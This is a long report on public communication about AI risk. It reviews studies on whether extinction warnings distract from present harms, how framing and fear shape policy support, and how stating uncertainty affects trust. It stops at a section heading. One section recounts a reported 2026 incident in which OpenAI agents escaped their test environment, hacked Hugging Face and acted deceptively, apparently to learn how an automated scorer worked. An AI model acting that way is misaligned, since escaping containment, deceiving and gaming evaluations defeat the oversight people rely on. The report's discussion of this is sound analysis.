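In Study 2, participants who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the distraction hypothesis predicts. The reason may be that a biased hiring program looks trivial next to the end of humanity. The p-value was below 0.005 before correction and 0.051 after it, just above the usual 5% threshold. A result at 0.051 is almost as strong as one at 0.049, so missing the threshold is a poor reason to dismiss the finding.

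Study 3 is a better reason, because it had 60% more participants and found a small rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. The range of effects compatible with this result, calculated from its uncorrected p-value of 0.45, runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A distraction effect as large as Study 2's is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible.

Study 3 differed from Study 2, however, in two ways that could each have affected the answers. It had no British participants, and each person rated every statement about a type of outcome, whereas in Study 2 each person rated one statement picked at random. The impact scale may also distinguish poorly between harms. Participants in Study 3 rated the impact of existential harms about the same as that of immediate ones, though few people who had thought about it would call human extinction no more significant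 than misinformation.

Hoes and Gilardi's results do not fully support the title of their article, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In the text, they say they found no "consistent evidence" of systematic distraction. Hoes was similarly careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" reducing alertness to present problems.

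Rating scales also let participants report high concern about every risk. A participant can rate both extinction and job loss a nine, but a legislator with limited time has to choose which bill to work on. The first two studies included a ranking task, which is closer to that choice, but the article's test of distraction uses only the ratings.

### Do people who fear one harm neglect the other?

Survey evidence supports the same conclusion as the experiments. Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025 and asked roughly half of them to rate their agreement with statements about AI from −3 to +3. Jamie Elsey and David Moss report the results in *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)* (2025).

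| Statement | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Ethical problems such as biased algorithms and privacy violations are a concern | 1.4 |
| AI poses significant danger | 1.2 |
| Ethical problems deserve attention over more speculative harms | 1.0 |
| Developers should speed AI up to gain its benefits instead of focusing on risks | −0.3 |

People who agreed with one of the three statements about risk tended to agree with the others they saw. This held even for the statement that put ethics ahead of speculative harms, although it plays down the severe dangers described in the one above it. Each participant saw only one of the two ethics statements, and agreement was higher for the one that left out the comparison with speculative harms. Elsey and Moss suspect that most people have a general tendency to worry about AI, and that advocates who disparage one another's causes are unusual.

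Some people's tendency to agree with almost any survey statement may explain part of the positive correlations, but not all of it, because agreement with speeding up AI was negatively correlated with agreement with the statements about risk. A more serious limitation is that the correlations compare different people at one moment. Someone who worries about both extinction and bias might still think less about bias during a month of stories about extinction. Still, the survey results make it unlikely that the public has divided into two camps, each indifferent to the other's fears.

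### News space

Hoes and Gilardi could not have tested the claim about news space, because they gave the headlines to their participants. In real life, a story about extinction may replace one about wrongful arrests, which the reader then never sees. Their control group read nothing, so the estimates show the effect of adding extinction headlines to what people already knew. Comparing the existential group with the immediate-harms group would come closer to measuring replacement, but it still would not show what editors choose to print.

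Article counts don't suggest that coverage of extinction has crowded out coverage of other harms. Extinction appeared in 7.2% of the articles about AI's harms that Allaham and colleagues studied. Discrimination and bias, which are central to Hanna and Bender's complaint, appeared in 13.0%, privacy in 13.6%, and economic harms in 25.3%. The largest regional share for existential risks was 9.0%, in Europe and the Middle East. Environmental damage appeared in only 1.9% of articles worldwide, which supports Bender's point that it gets little coverage, but stories about extinction seem too few to be the main cause. Because the researchers pooled nearly three years of articles, these shares can't show whether coverage of bias fell in the weeks when coverage of extinction rose.

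In 2023 Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance, used Google search data to examine whether interest in existential risk draws attention away from AI's present harms. Searches for algorithmic bias and AI ethics rose after the warnings that spring. He used a simple statistical model to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in other topics, and for most of them he couldn't distinguish the effect from zero. When interest in existential risk rose, searches for copyright seemed to fall, while searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, seemed to increase. He called this weak evidence because other events could have affected both kinds of search at once. His data also end in 2023, before the much louder warnings of 2026.

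### Money and lawmaking

Grunewald also looked at grants. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1 million over three years in 2021, then $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, after the extinction statement. So at least one of the hypothesis's leading proponents kept that funder. But foundations often take months to decide on a grant, and a slower shift in priorities would not have shown up yet.

Campaigners against existential risk have far more money than people working on present harms. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute received over $600 million for such work. This funding makes their concerns likely to get a hearing, but it doesn't show that research on bias lost money as a result. That would be true only if the donors would otherwise have funded research on bias.

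The most specific allegation about lawmaking appears in Spiked's *AI hysteria is out of control* (2023). It cites a Politico investigation which found that an organisation tied to leading AI firms was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think-tanks. Spiked adds that the fellows helped put fear of an AI apocalypse at the top of the American policy agenda. This is a second-hand account in an opinion piece, and the fellows' presence doesn't show which bills they delayed or displaced.

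The bills themselves are mostly about present harms, at least in American states. Counts for 2025 differ because organisations define an AI bill differently:

- MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* (2025) counted 1,080 bills, of which 301 dealt with deepfakes. Governors had signed 68 of those.
- AEI's *More than 1000 AI bills later, here's what states are actually doing* describes a University of Florida analysis in which the largest topic, with 20% of bills, was how the public sector governs AI.
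- Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI* counted 260 measures by late June, 22 of which had passed, and found that "prohibit" and "disclosure" were among the most common words in their summaries.
- In the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025 SUPPLEMENTAL* (2025), 41.9% of 210 bills aimed at industry concerned particular uses of AI, such as in health care, employment and finance.

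States enacted only about 9% of the bills in Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025), and most of those dealt with government use or investment strategy and placed no direct duties on companies. Broad rules for high-risk automated decisions, which are close to what Hanna and Bender want, faced setbacks. This record gives some support to their complaint that governments are failing to regulate present harms. The evidence that talk of extinction is to blame is much weaker, since objections about cost and competitiveness, like those J. D. Vance raised in Paris, could explain the same failures.

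California's experience in 2024 can be read as evidence for or against the distraction hypothesis. The legislature passed SB 1047, a bill aimed largely at catastrophic risk from the biggest models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it but signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content. Swoboda and colleagues cite these events, along with the attention to bias, fraud and job losses in Biden's executive order on AI, as evidence that leaders had not abandoned present harms. But a critic could reply that legislators spent months on a bill about catastrophe that never became law, which is the waste of time the hypothesis describes. Choosing between these readings would require knowing what legislators would otherwise have done with those months.

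Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported. (One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute.) They concede that some distraction is possible, because the two kinds of risk can call for different measures. For example, removing biased and toxic material from training data helps with present harms but may do nothing to prevent a takeover.

The claim that talk of extinction draws concern away from present harms is most plausible for summits and specialist institutes, where short agendas force organisers to leave things out. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites research by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. The review treats the effect on funding and regulatory attention as an open question. *Confronting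 Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the opposite complaint, that existing regulation deals piecemeal with privacy, discrimination and consumer safety and neglects the existential threat.

### Does a severe risk deserve attention anyway?

Talk of extinction could distract people and still be worth having. Price, a philosopher, defends such talk with a rule he calls "big bang, low bar": the more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency doctors follow this rule when they examine many patients who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing a real one is much worse than examining someone unnecessarily.

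Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about the effect of cold on its seals. NASA's managers had aimed for a catastrophic failure in no more than 1 in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Price suggests a much stricter standard for a technology that might kill everyone. Commercial aviation has about 100,000 flights a day and roughly three serious accidents a year, or around one accident per ten million flights, and he treats this rate as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk. By that standard, anyone who dismisses the danger must be almost certain that it isn't real. Price says Nature's editors could not have had the expertise for such certainty, and he calls their dismissiveness "little short of reckless".

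Price considers the objection that nobody has objective probabilities for AI. He replies that the Challenger engineers had no large trials to draw on either, and that doing nothing is also a choice. Another objection, known as Pascal's mugging, is that the rule would let anyone demand attention by describing a big enough disaster. He answers that the probabilities people claim for AI catastrophe are "very far from tiny".

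That answer is the weakest part of his case. The probabilities come from the experts' opinions, and a sceptic who thinks those opinions are guesses has no reason to lower the bar. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* argues that such unusual political concern needs a correspondingly strong argument, and disputes recent versions of the claim that AI systems would seek power. False alarms can also do harm. An unnecessary heart test is cheap, but halting AI development unnecessarily might delay useful medicines, and CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* warns that exaggerated fear can lead to bad policy. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) adds that global priorities should be urgent as well as important, which is a reason to deal with a war or a pandemic first.

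These are good reasons to oppose expensive measures, but not to stop discussing the risk. If the probability is disputed, somebody has to investigate it, which costs little compared with a moratorium. Price's rule justifies testing models and examining incidents such as the one at Hugging Face. A government that wants to halt development, or to devote most of its legislative time to extinction, needs evidence that the danger is likely enough to justify doing so and that its proposal would reduce the danger.

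Price thinks the same institutions should handle present harms and extinction risks, partly because decisions about today's systems can limit what people can do later. Brauner and Chan similarly argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that work on current problems could help prevent extinction threats. When a measure serves both purposes, as a duty to report serious AI incidents might, a minister can argue for it without first deciding which danger is worse.

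## How theme, emotion and examples change concern and support for policy

An official who wants the public to support AI regulation can talk about lost jobs or extinction, in a frightening or hopeful tone, and use statistics or the story of one victim. Researchers and campaigners have tested these choices. In one American test, people found messages about existential risk the least compelling. In another, a frightening article about AI catastrophe raised support for a pause in development more than two gentler articles did. These findings can both be right because the first test measured how compelling people found the messages, while the second measured changes in their support for a policy.

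### Which themes people choose

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. It tested three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling.

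Messages about jobs scored highest, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk scored lowest. Trippenbach and colleagues call existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in their detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

This method, called maximum difference scaling, ranks messages but does not measure whether any of them changes a belief. In the simplest way of scoring, a message gets the number of times people chose it as best, minus the number of times they chose it as worst, divided by the number of times they saw it. Suppose four messages would change one person's willingness to sign a petition, on a scale from 0 to 100, in one of these two ways:

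| Message | Change in case A | Change in case B | Score in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | +12 | +1 | +1 |
| Children | +11 | 0 | 0 |
| Weapons | +10 | −1 | 0 |
| Extinction | +9 | −2 | −1 |

In case A, every message works, and the extinction message works almost as well as the jobs message. In case B, the extinction message backfires. A person who knows what persuades her would pick jobs as best and extinction as worst in both cases, so the scores are identical. Each question produces one "best" and one "worst", so the scores always add up to zero, and some messages must score below zero even if all of them persuade people. Real participants may also misjudge what would move them to act.

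Forcing people to choose stops them from rating everything highly, and it produces a lot of data. Each message appeared about 3,500 times (1,063 × 15 × 4 ÷ 18), so the ranking of these particular messages is probably reliable. But three messages are a small sample of everything someone could say about extinction, and one message can change a theme's average a lot. The mental health theme's average was low mainly because of a line about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real. People chose the other mental health messages as best and worst about equally often.

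Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction scored badly because it is remote from people's lives. They suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate the speed of exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers they cannot connect to their own lives. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that this happens with AI. Their ranking only partly fits this explanation, because weapons of mass destruction scored above mental health, even though far more people have experienced mental health problems.

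They also point to Google searches. Few people searched for "AI extinction", apart from a small peak in 2023 when the Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement. Searches for "AI suicide" and "AI regulation" both rose sharply in August 2025, after news of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. This is useful evidence of what catches people's attention, but a parent who searches for news about chatbots may have no view on regulation.

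Two of the four authors work at the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI, one works at Blue State, a campaign agency, and one works at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They have an interest in finding that the right campaign would work, but no obvious motive to play down the risk of extinction, since they want rules that would reduce catastrophic risks and say that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act.

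### Wanting action and taking it

A high-scoring theme may still fail to make people act. In the Seismic Foundation's focus groups, participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw the danger to jobs as connected to politics. Many thought retraining was their own responsibility.

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested messages about jobs on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. They randomly assigned participants to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation and AI by a fictitious politician, or no statement. In the pessimistic statement, the politician warned of fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers.

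Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

However, the pessimistic statement had no significant effect on whether people said they would sign a petition about AI, and the other two statements reduced willingness to sign by about three points. About 43% of all participants said they would sign one, but only about 3% did so when the researchers gave them a link at the end of the survey. A warning about jobs can therefore increase demand for government action without making people more likely to act themselves. This matters to campaigners who need volunteers, and perhaps less to officials who only need public consent for a new law.

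### Fear, hope and the belief that regulation would work

Writers can choose tone separately from theme, so they can be frightening about jobs or hopeful about preventing extinction. Johanna Roniger's master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* (2024), varied the tone while keeping the theme roughly constant. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.) Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles. All three explained that AI seemed to be advancing rapidly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by getting out of control. The fear article covered only the dangers, the hope article emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

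The fear article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed article. On a seven-point scale, 9% of the fear article's readers called the existential risk from AI "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. The share who called the risk "extremely low" was a third of the control group's. The fear article also raised support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most. Readers who reported more fear were more likely to support the pause, and those who felt more hopeful were less likely to.

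The results for regulation were different. Roniger asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. All three articles raised support for this. Support was highest after the hope article, but the differences between the articles were not statistically significant. Fear increased support for regulation, and so did the belief that regulation would work (perceived efficacy). The hope article was less frightening than the fear article, but readers found it more credible and it made them more confident in regulation, which seems to have made up for the difference in fear.

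People may judge a pause in development and a new regulator differently because a pause is easier to explain. Someone who thinks a technology is dangerous can easily want its makers to stop, but to support a new agency they must also believe that officials could do the job.

Roniger calls the study "highly imperfect". It was her first of this kind, she tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses, and she found it hard to choose the right statistical analyses. Some of her results may therefore be false positives. She used only one article for each tone, so another difference between the articles, such as how well she argued a point, could explain part of the results. She assigned the articles at random but could not control how afraid readers felt. People who already feared AI probably felt more afraid while reading and were also more likely to want a pause. The study is therefore better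 evidence that the fear article raised support for a pause than that fear itself did.

Her result on efficacy fits what health researchers have found about fear appeals, messages meant to change opinion or behaviour by stressing a danger. In an influential 1992 theory, the communication scholar Kim Witte proposed that people who hear such a message first judge how serious the danger is and whether it could affect them. If they are worried enough, they then judge whether the recommended response would work and whether they could carry it out. A worried smoker tries to quit if she thinks she can, but otherwise she may try to get rid of the fear by avoiding the subject or deciding that doctors exaggerate.

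A 2015 meta-analysis by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 127 papers on fear appeals, most of them about health, with more than 27,000 participants. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations. An effect of that size would put the average person who received the message ahead of about 61% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if the message had no effect. Messages worked better when they told people about an effective response, and the researchers found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. A smaller 2013 meta-analysis by Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues was less encouraging. It covered experiments that varied both the threat and the efficacy of the response, and in those, a stronger threat changed behaviour only if people also believed they could do something about it.

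Both meta-analyses suggest that a warning should come with a workable response, but they apply to AI only loosely. Smokers can quit, but voters can't inspect an AI laboratory, so for them a workable response depends mostly on whether the government would do something useful. Few Americans trust the federal government to make decisions about AI. Health campaigners also usually know how dangerous the behaviour they warn against is, whereas nobody knows how afraid people should be of an AI takeover. An official therefore can't justify using a message about takeover by showing that it frightens people effectively.

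A frightening text can also weaken confidence in safety testing. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major harms from AI. Afterwards, the participants had a less favourable view of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing could make AI safe. This loss of confidence would be awkward for a government whose main response is to test models, as Britain's has been, because people who think testing won't help may have little reason to support a testing institute.

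The evidence for both changes is strong, but the study had no control group for the Doomsday packet and only compared the same people's answers before and after reading it. The task took the average participant 38 minutes, and some may have changed their answers because they were thinking about AI for the first time in months, or because they guessed what the researchers expected. Results on loss of control were inconclusive, and views on whether AI would replace human workers seem not to have changed, so reading about one danger evidently doesn't make people more worried about all of them.

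Hou and colleagues chose alarming texts for this test because Palm and colleagues had found in 2025 that emphasizing risk could change people's views of AI. In that experiment, people read mock news articles about either AI's benefits or its risks, and which article they read affected their support for developing AI further.

The main purpose of Hou's study was to test whether describing AI as though it were human affects readers' views. Another 718 people read neutral explanations of AI systems, either in human terms (nobody understands how the models "think") or in plainer ones (nobody understands the mechanisms behind them). The wording made little or no difference to their views. At least over a single reading, a text's content seems to matter more than whether its verbs make AI sound human.

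### Reassurance

Some communicators want to reduce fear of a takeover. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises advocates who want the public to think about bias and social justice. It recommends defining AI as a computer process for finding patterns in large amounts of data, and adding that AI isn't aware or conscious as people are. In focus groups and interviews, people who had said AI might "take over" seemed reassured when they heard this.

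The claim about reassurance rests on 36 focus group participants and 100 interviewees, out of 8,255 people in the project. The other evidence comes mainly from survey experiments that FrameWorks Institute ran with 7,867 adults between July 2022 and March 2023, before the first of the big public warnings. The messages were about bias, and none of the survey questions were about takeover. Explaining how people design, train and monitor AI reduced agreement that AI doesn't need humans by 4% to 6% compared with the control group. The surveys also measured support for policies, but the graphs the institute published to support its advice cover only beliefs about AI.

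The reassuring message also addresses the fear poorly, because the argument for takeover does not require AI to be conscious. Hearing that AI has no feelings could reasonably comfort someone who worries that a machine might hate people, but it is irrelevant to the worry that a machine might resist being switched off. Experts disagree about whether people could control much more capable systems, so an official who adopted FrameWorks Institute's wording, which treats the existential threat as a misconception, would be taking a side without saying so.

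### Victims

People often respond more strongly to one person's suffering than to statistics. An experiment with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia tested whether this holds for AI risks. Each participant read a short story about one kind of risk, such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or the design of chemical weapons. Every story had one version about an individual victim and another that gave statistics on the scale of the problem.

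Participants were more concerned about AI after reading any of the stories, but the stories about an individual raised concern significantly more. Participants also found those stories more vivid, and a statistical analysis suggested that vividness explained the difference. As with fear in Roniger's study, the researchers did not assign vividness directly, so this explanation is less certain than the effect.

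Trippenbach and colleagues found that emotionally vivid storytelling did worse than plain statements of risk in their test. This is compatible with the result of the victim experiment. A single sentence, like the line about the AI therapist, can't hold much of a story, whereas participants in the victim experiment had time to get to know somebody. The victim experiment also measured a change in concern, which Trippenbach and colleagues' ranking did not.

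It is hard to find an individual victim of an AI takeover, because none has happened. The most compelling story in the experiment was about someone harmed by a nerve agent that AI had helped to design, and it was the only one based on a hypothetical future rather than a news report. This might encourage campaigners to invent victims, but an official who did so would risk misleading people about what has already happened, unless the audience knew the story was fiction.

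Real cases can also mislead, because people tend to judge how common something is by how easily they can think of an example (the availability heuristic). Trippenbach and colleagues note that people may therefore overestimate how common chatbot-linked suicides are, and they also recommend such stories to make the issue seem more important to people. A minister can mention a real death without exaggerating, but he should also say whether anyone knows how often such deaths occur. Nobody has tested how much of the extra concern such a story creates would remain if he did.

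### A real incident

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face gave communicators a recent case involving real AI agents, which warnings about loss of control had lacked. Engagious, an opinion-research firm, wanted to find a persuasive case for AI safety rules. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, in late July and mid-August, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen to a script.

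The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because the heads of AI companies (Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei) had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment, hacked another company and acted deceptively. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says risks that had looked like conjecture or fearmongering in July now seemed plausible.

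It makes sense that an event would persuade people who distrust the messenger, since they can check with other sources whether it happened. But the messenger does not always matter this much. In an online experiment about AI's environmental impact, it made little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message. Neither sells AI, so distrust of the speaker was probably a smaller problem.

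The focus groups can't show how much of the change was due to the incident. Engagious did not randomly assign people to the two scripts, and the two rounds took place on different dates. The firm also dropped the claim that AI makes people "dumber", which had not been persuasive, and argued instead that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. The August script also acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction. This may have made sceptics more willing to listen, and participants responded by mentioning *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*. The published summary contains no scores and no number of participants. To isolate the effect of the incident, researchers would need to randomly assign people to two scripts that differ only in that passage.

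If the incident did change people's minds, it may have convinced them of more than the evidence supports. METR found that the agents attacked mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, which is weak evidence that AI systems will seek lasting power. Engagious describes the attack as science fiction becoming reality. A listener who hears "deception" and "escape" just before a passage about AI threatening humanity could easily conclude that the agents were trying to take over. An official could tell the same story and explain the agents' goal, which would make it more accurate but might make it less frightening.

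The groups' reactions to policy support the idea that efficacy matters. In July, participants supported the six proposed measures whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. The measures included government testing, compulsory incident reporting and an emergency "kill switch". Conservatives distrusted bureaucracy and were more receptive to specific measures than to "more regulation". Some liberals feared that companies would ignore the rules or that the government would enforce them badly. One woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?", a concern that making her more afraid of AI would not address.

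### Why a low-ranked message can still persuade

Two other studies measured how people respond to long arguments that AI could cause human extinction. Alexia Georgiadis (2023), in *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public*, showed 500 people news articles or videos about existential risk from AI. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos had a larger effect than articles. About 40% of participants moved AI up their list of possible causes of extinction or added it for the first time, but the study counted anyone who moved it down as unaffected, so this overstates the net change. Georgiadis worked for the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness of such risks.

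The other study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed attendees of a talk at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares presented the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for 13 minutes, then answered counterarguments and questions for about 50 minutes. Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed surveys both before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, assuming that companies could develop AI largely unimpeded, rose from about 50% to about 70%.

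That jump makes the event look more influential than it was. Participants chose from wide ranges, such as 40–60%, and the median happened to cross from one range to the next. The mean rose by only about six points, and 61% of participants did not change their answer. People who knew little about the subject beforehand moved by 12 points on average, while none of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate and two lowered it. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, so the results are of little use for predicting how the general public would react. Soares is also one of the study's two authors.

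Neither study had a control group, so some of the change in each probably came from people answering the same question twice. The table compares both studies with the other tests.

| Study | Design | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 people chose between messages | Which message would most make them act | Jobs highest, existential risk lowest; no measure of change |
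| Battiston and colleagues | Random assignment; 11,418 people | Wanting politicians to intervene | +6.7 points after a warning about jobs |
| Roniger | Random assignment; 1,200 people | Calling existential risk "extremely high" | 9% after the fear article, 2% in the control group |
| Experiment with victims' stories | Two versions of each story; 1,794 people | Concern about AI risks | Larger rise after a story about one victim than after statistics |
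| Hou and colleagues, Doomsday packet | Before and after; 97 people | Several views of AI | Less favourable view of AI's impact and of safety testing; unclear on loss of control |
| FrameWorks Institute | Survey experiments; 7,867 people | Belief that AI doesn't need humans | 4% to 6% lower after an explanation of people's role |
| Georgiadis | Before and after; 500 people | Estimated chance of extinction from AI | 13.5% to 20.3% |
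| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | Before and after; 89 attendees | Estimated chance of extinction or disempowerment | Mean from 50.5% to 56.9% |
| Engagious | Two rounds of focus groups | Whether catastrophic risk seemed plausible | "Sizable" effect; no figures |

The sizes of these effects aren't comparable, because some are measured in points of probability and others in points of support for a policy. But the table does show why extinction can rank last in one study and still change minds in others. Trippenbach asked people to compare extinction with other themes, whereas Roniger compared people who had read about catastrophe with people who had not. Trippenbach's result is what we would expect in case A of the earlier example, where the extinction message raises willingness to act by nine points and still comes last. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments also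 found that such messages change minds, as even a few headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing such harm.

The studies also differ in whether participants read an article, which has room to explain how a catastrophe might happen, or only a single line. Someone who dismisses a slogan about extinction because it sounds like a film might still follow an argument over several paragraphs.

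Trippenbach tested the effect of a theme, while Roniger tested the effect of an emotion. All three of Roniger's articles were about catastrophe, so her results don't show whether a frightening article about jobs would have raised support for a pause even more. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to read articles about jobs, children or extinction that were equally long and frightening, and then ask everyone the same questions.

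The ranking gives a campaigner with room for one slogan a good reason to choose jobs or children. But if an AI company reports that it has lost control of a system, a minister has to talk about that danger, even though jobs poll better. The experiments can still help her decide how to explain it. They suggest including a real example and a response that people believe would work.

### How long the effects last

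Almost all of these researchers measured opinions right after people read or heard the message. Georgiadis did not test how long the change lasted, and cited only earlier research suggesting that about half of such effects tend to persist. Roniger asked what people intended to do in the next six months but did not check whether they did it.

Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of their participants again about two months after the first survey and found no remaining effect of the politicians' statements on demand for intervention or support for any particular policy. They note that much had happened in between, including Donald Trump's election and the fall of the German government. They also cite earlier work suggesting that the effects of messages that mainly bring an idea to mind fade faster than those of messages that give people new information.

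The follow-up survey may have missed a small effect. If its sample was split about evenly, each of the four groups had around 750 people, and the margin of error on a difference between two groups would be about five percentage points. The survey would probably have detected the original 6.7-point effect, but it could easily have missed an effect of two or three points.

This evidence also concerns a single message about jobs that people read once, so it does not show how quickly people forget an incident such as the Hugging Face attack, or how they respond to similar warnings every week. Repeating a warning might give it a lasting effect, or it might make people stop listening. None of the studies tested this, so if support for regulation rises the day after a speech, officials have little reason to expect the increase to last until a vote months later.

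## What admitting uncertainty does to public trust

An official who describes an AI risk honestly often has to admit that nobody knows how large it is. Many scientists and journalists avoid such admissions because they expect to lose the public's trust. Experiments suggest that speakers lose less trust than they fear when they give a measured number and say how far off it could be. The results are less reassuring for vague caveats and for disagreement among experts, and an official who talks about AI takeover can hardly avoid mentioning that disagreement.

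### A range compared with a vague caveat

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) describes five experiments with 5,780 participants. The researchers asked participants separately how much they trusted a number and how much they trusted the people who produced it.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. The unemployment text gave an official estimate of 1,484,000 people out of work. A control group saw only the estimate. A second group also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000". A third group also read that there was some uncertainty around the estimate and that it "could be somewhat higher or lower".

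On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number across the three topics was 4.52 in the control group, 4.31 among people who saw a range and 3.51 among those who read the caveat. The range barely changed trust in the report's writers, but the caveat reduced it from 4.55 to 4.19.

The researchers then pooled their first four experiments. The table shows the average effects in standard deviations.

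| What people rated | Best estimate with a range | Best estimate with a vague caveat |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

About 71% of the control group trusted the number more than the average person who read the caveat did, and about 56% trusted it more than the average person who saw the range did. The −0.03 is too small to distinguish from zero.

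Losing some trust in the number is not necessarily bad. Someone who assumed that officials count the unemployed exactly should become less confident in the number on learning that they don't. Trusting the source less is harder to justify, since the people who produced the number have been more candid.

The caveat that the unemployment figure could be "somewhat higher or lower" probably damaged trust more than the numerical range did because it left readers to guess the size of the error. The range extended less than 5% either side of the estimate. People who read the caveat thought the figure was much more uncertain than people who saw the range did, although both messages described the same estimate.

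In the second experiment, doubling or halving the range barely changed how uncertain people thought the number was. Few people know the normal margin of error for unemployment figures, so participants may not have been able to tell whether a range was wide. The caveat again reduced trust in the number, but this time not in the source.

The third experiment used a news story in which unemployment had fallen by 116,000. Calling this "an estimated 116,000" did not reduce trust, but apparently only because readers didn't take "estimated" as a sign of uncertainty. Adding a range from 17,000 to 215,000 to the best estimate did not significantly reduce trust in the figure, but giving the range alone did. This matters for AI takeover because experts have no agreed best estimate.

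Unemployment statistics rarely make people angry, so the fourth experiment used figures on migration from the European Union to Britain. People with negative views of immigration trusted the figures and the civil servants responsible for them less than other people did. But admitting uncertainty had about the same effect on both groups, and no wording significantly reduced trust in the civil servants.

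The fifth experiment took place on the BBC News website on 15 October 2019. Visitors to a live story saw one of three versions of the unemployment rate, chosen at random: "3.9%", "an estimated 3.9%" or "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Among the 1,531 people in the final sample, those who saw the range thought the rate less certain than did the control group, who saw only "3.9%". They trusted the rate, the statisticians and the journalist about as much as the control group did.

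This is good evidence that giving a range in a real news story is safe, at least with readers who already trust the statisticians (on average, these readers rated their trustworthiness at 5.28 out of 7). The BBC experiment did not test the vague caveat, so it can't show how much harm one does outside a survey.

Admitting uncertainty did not increase trust in any of the five experiments. This casts doubt on the claim that any loss of confidence "is offset by an increase in trust", which appears in *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, an explanation of how the European Food Safety Authority handles uncertainty.

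An average effect near zero can also mask opposite reactions. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of earlier research, reports that in studies of health and environmental risks, between 25% and 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% took it as a sign of the opposite. An official who gives a range should therefore expect some people to think she is hiding something, even if average trust barely changes.

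### COVID-19 figures for today and next week

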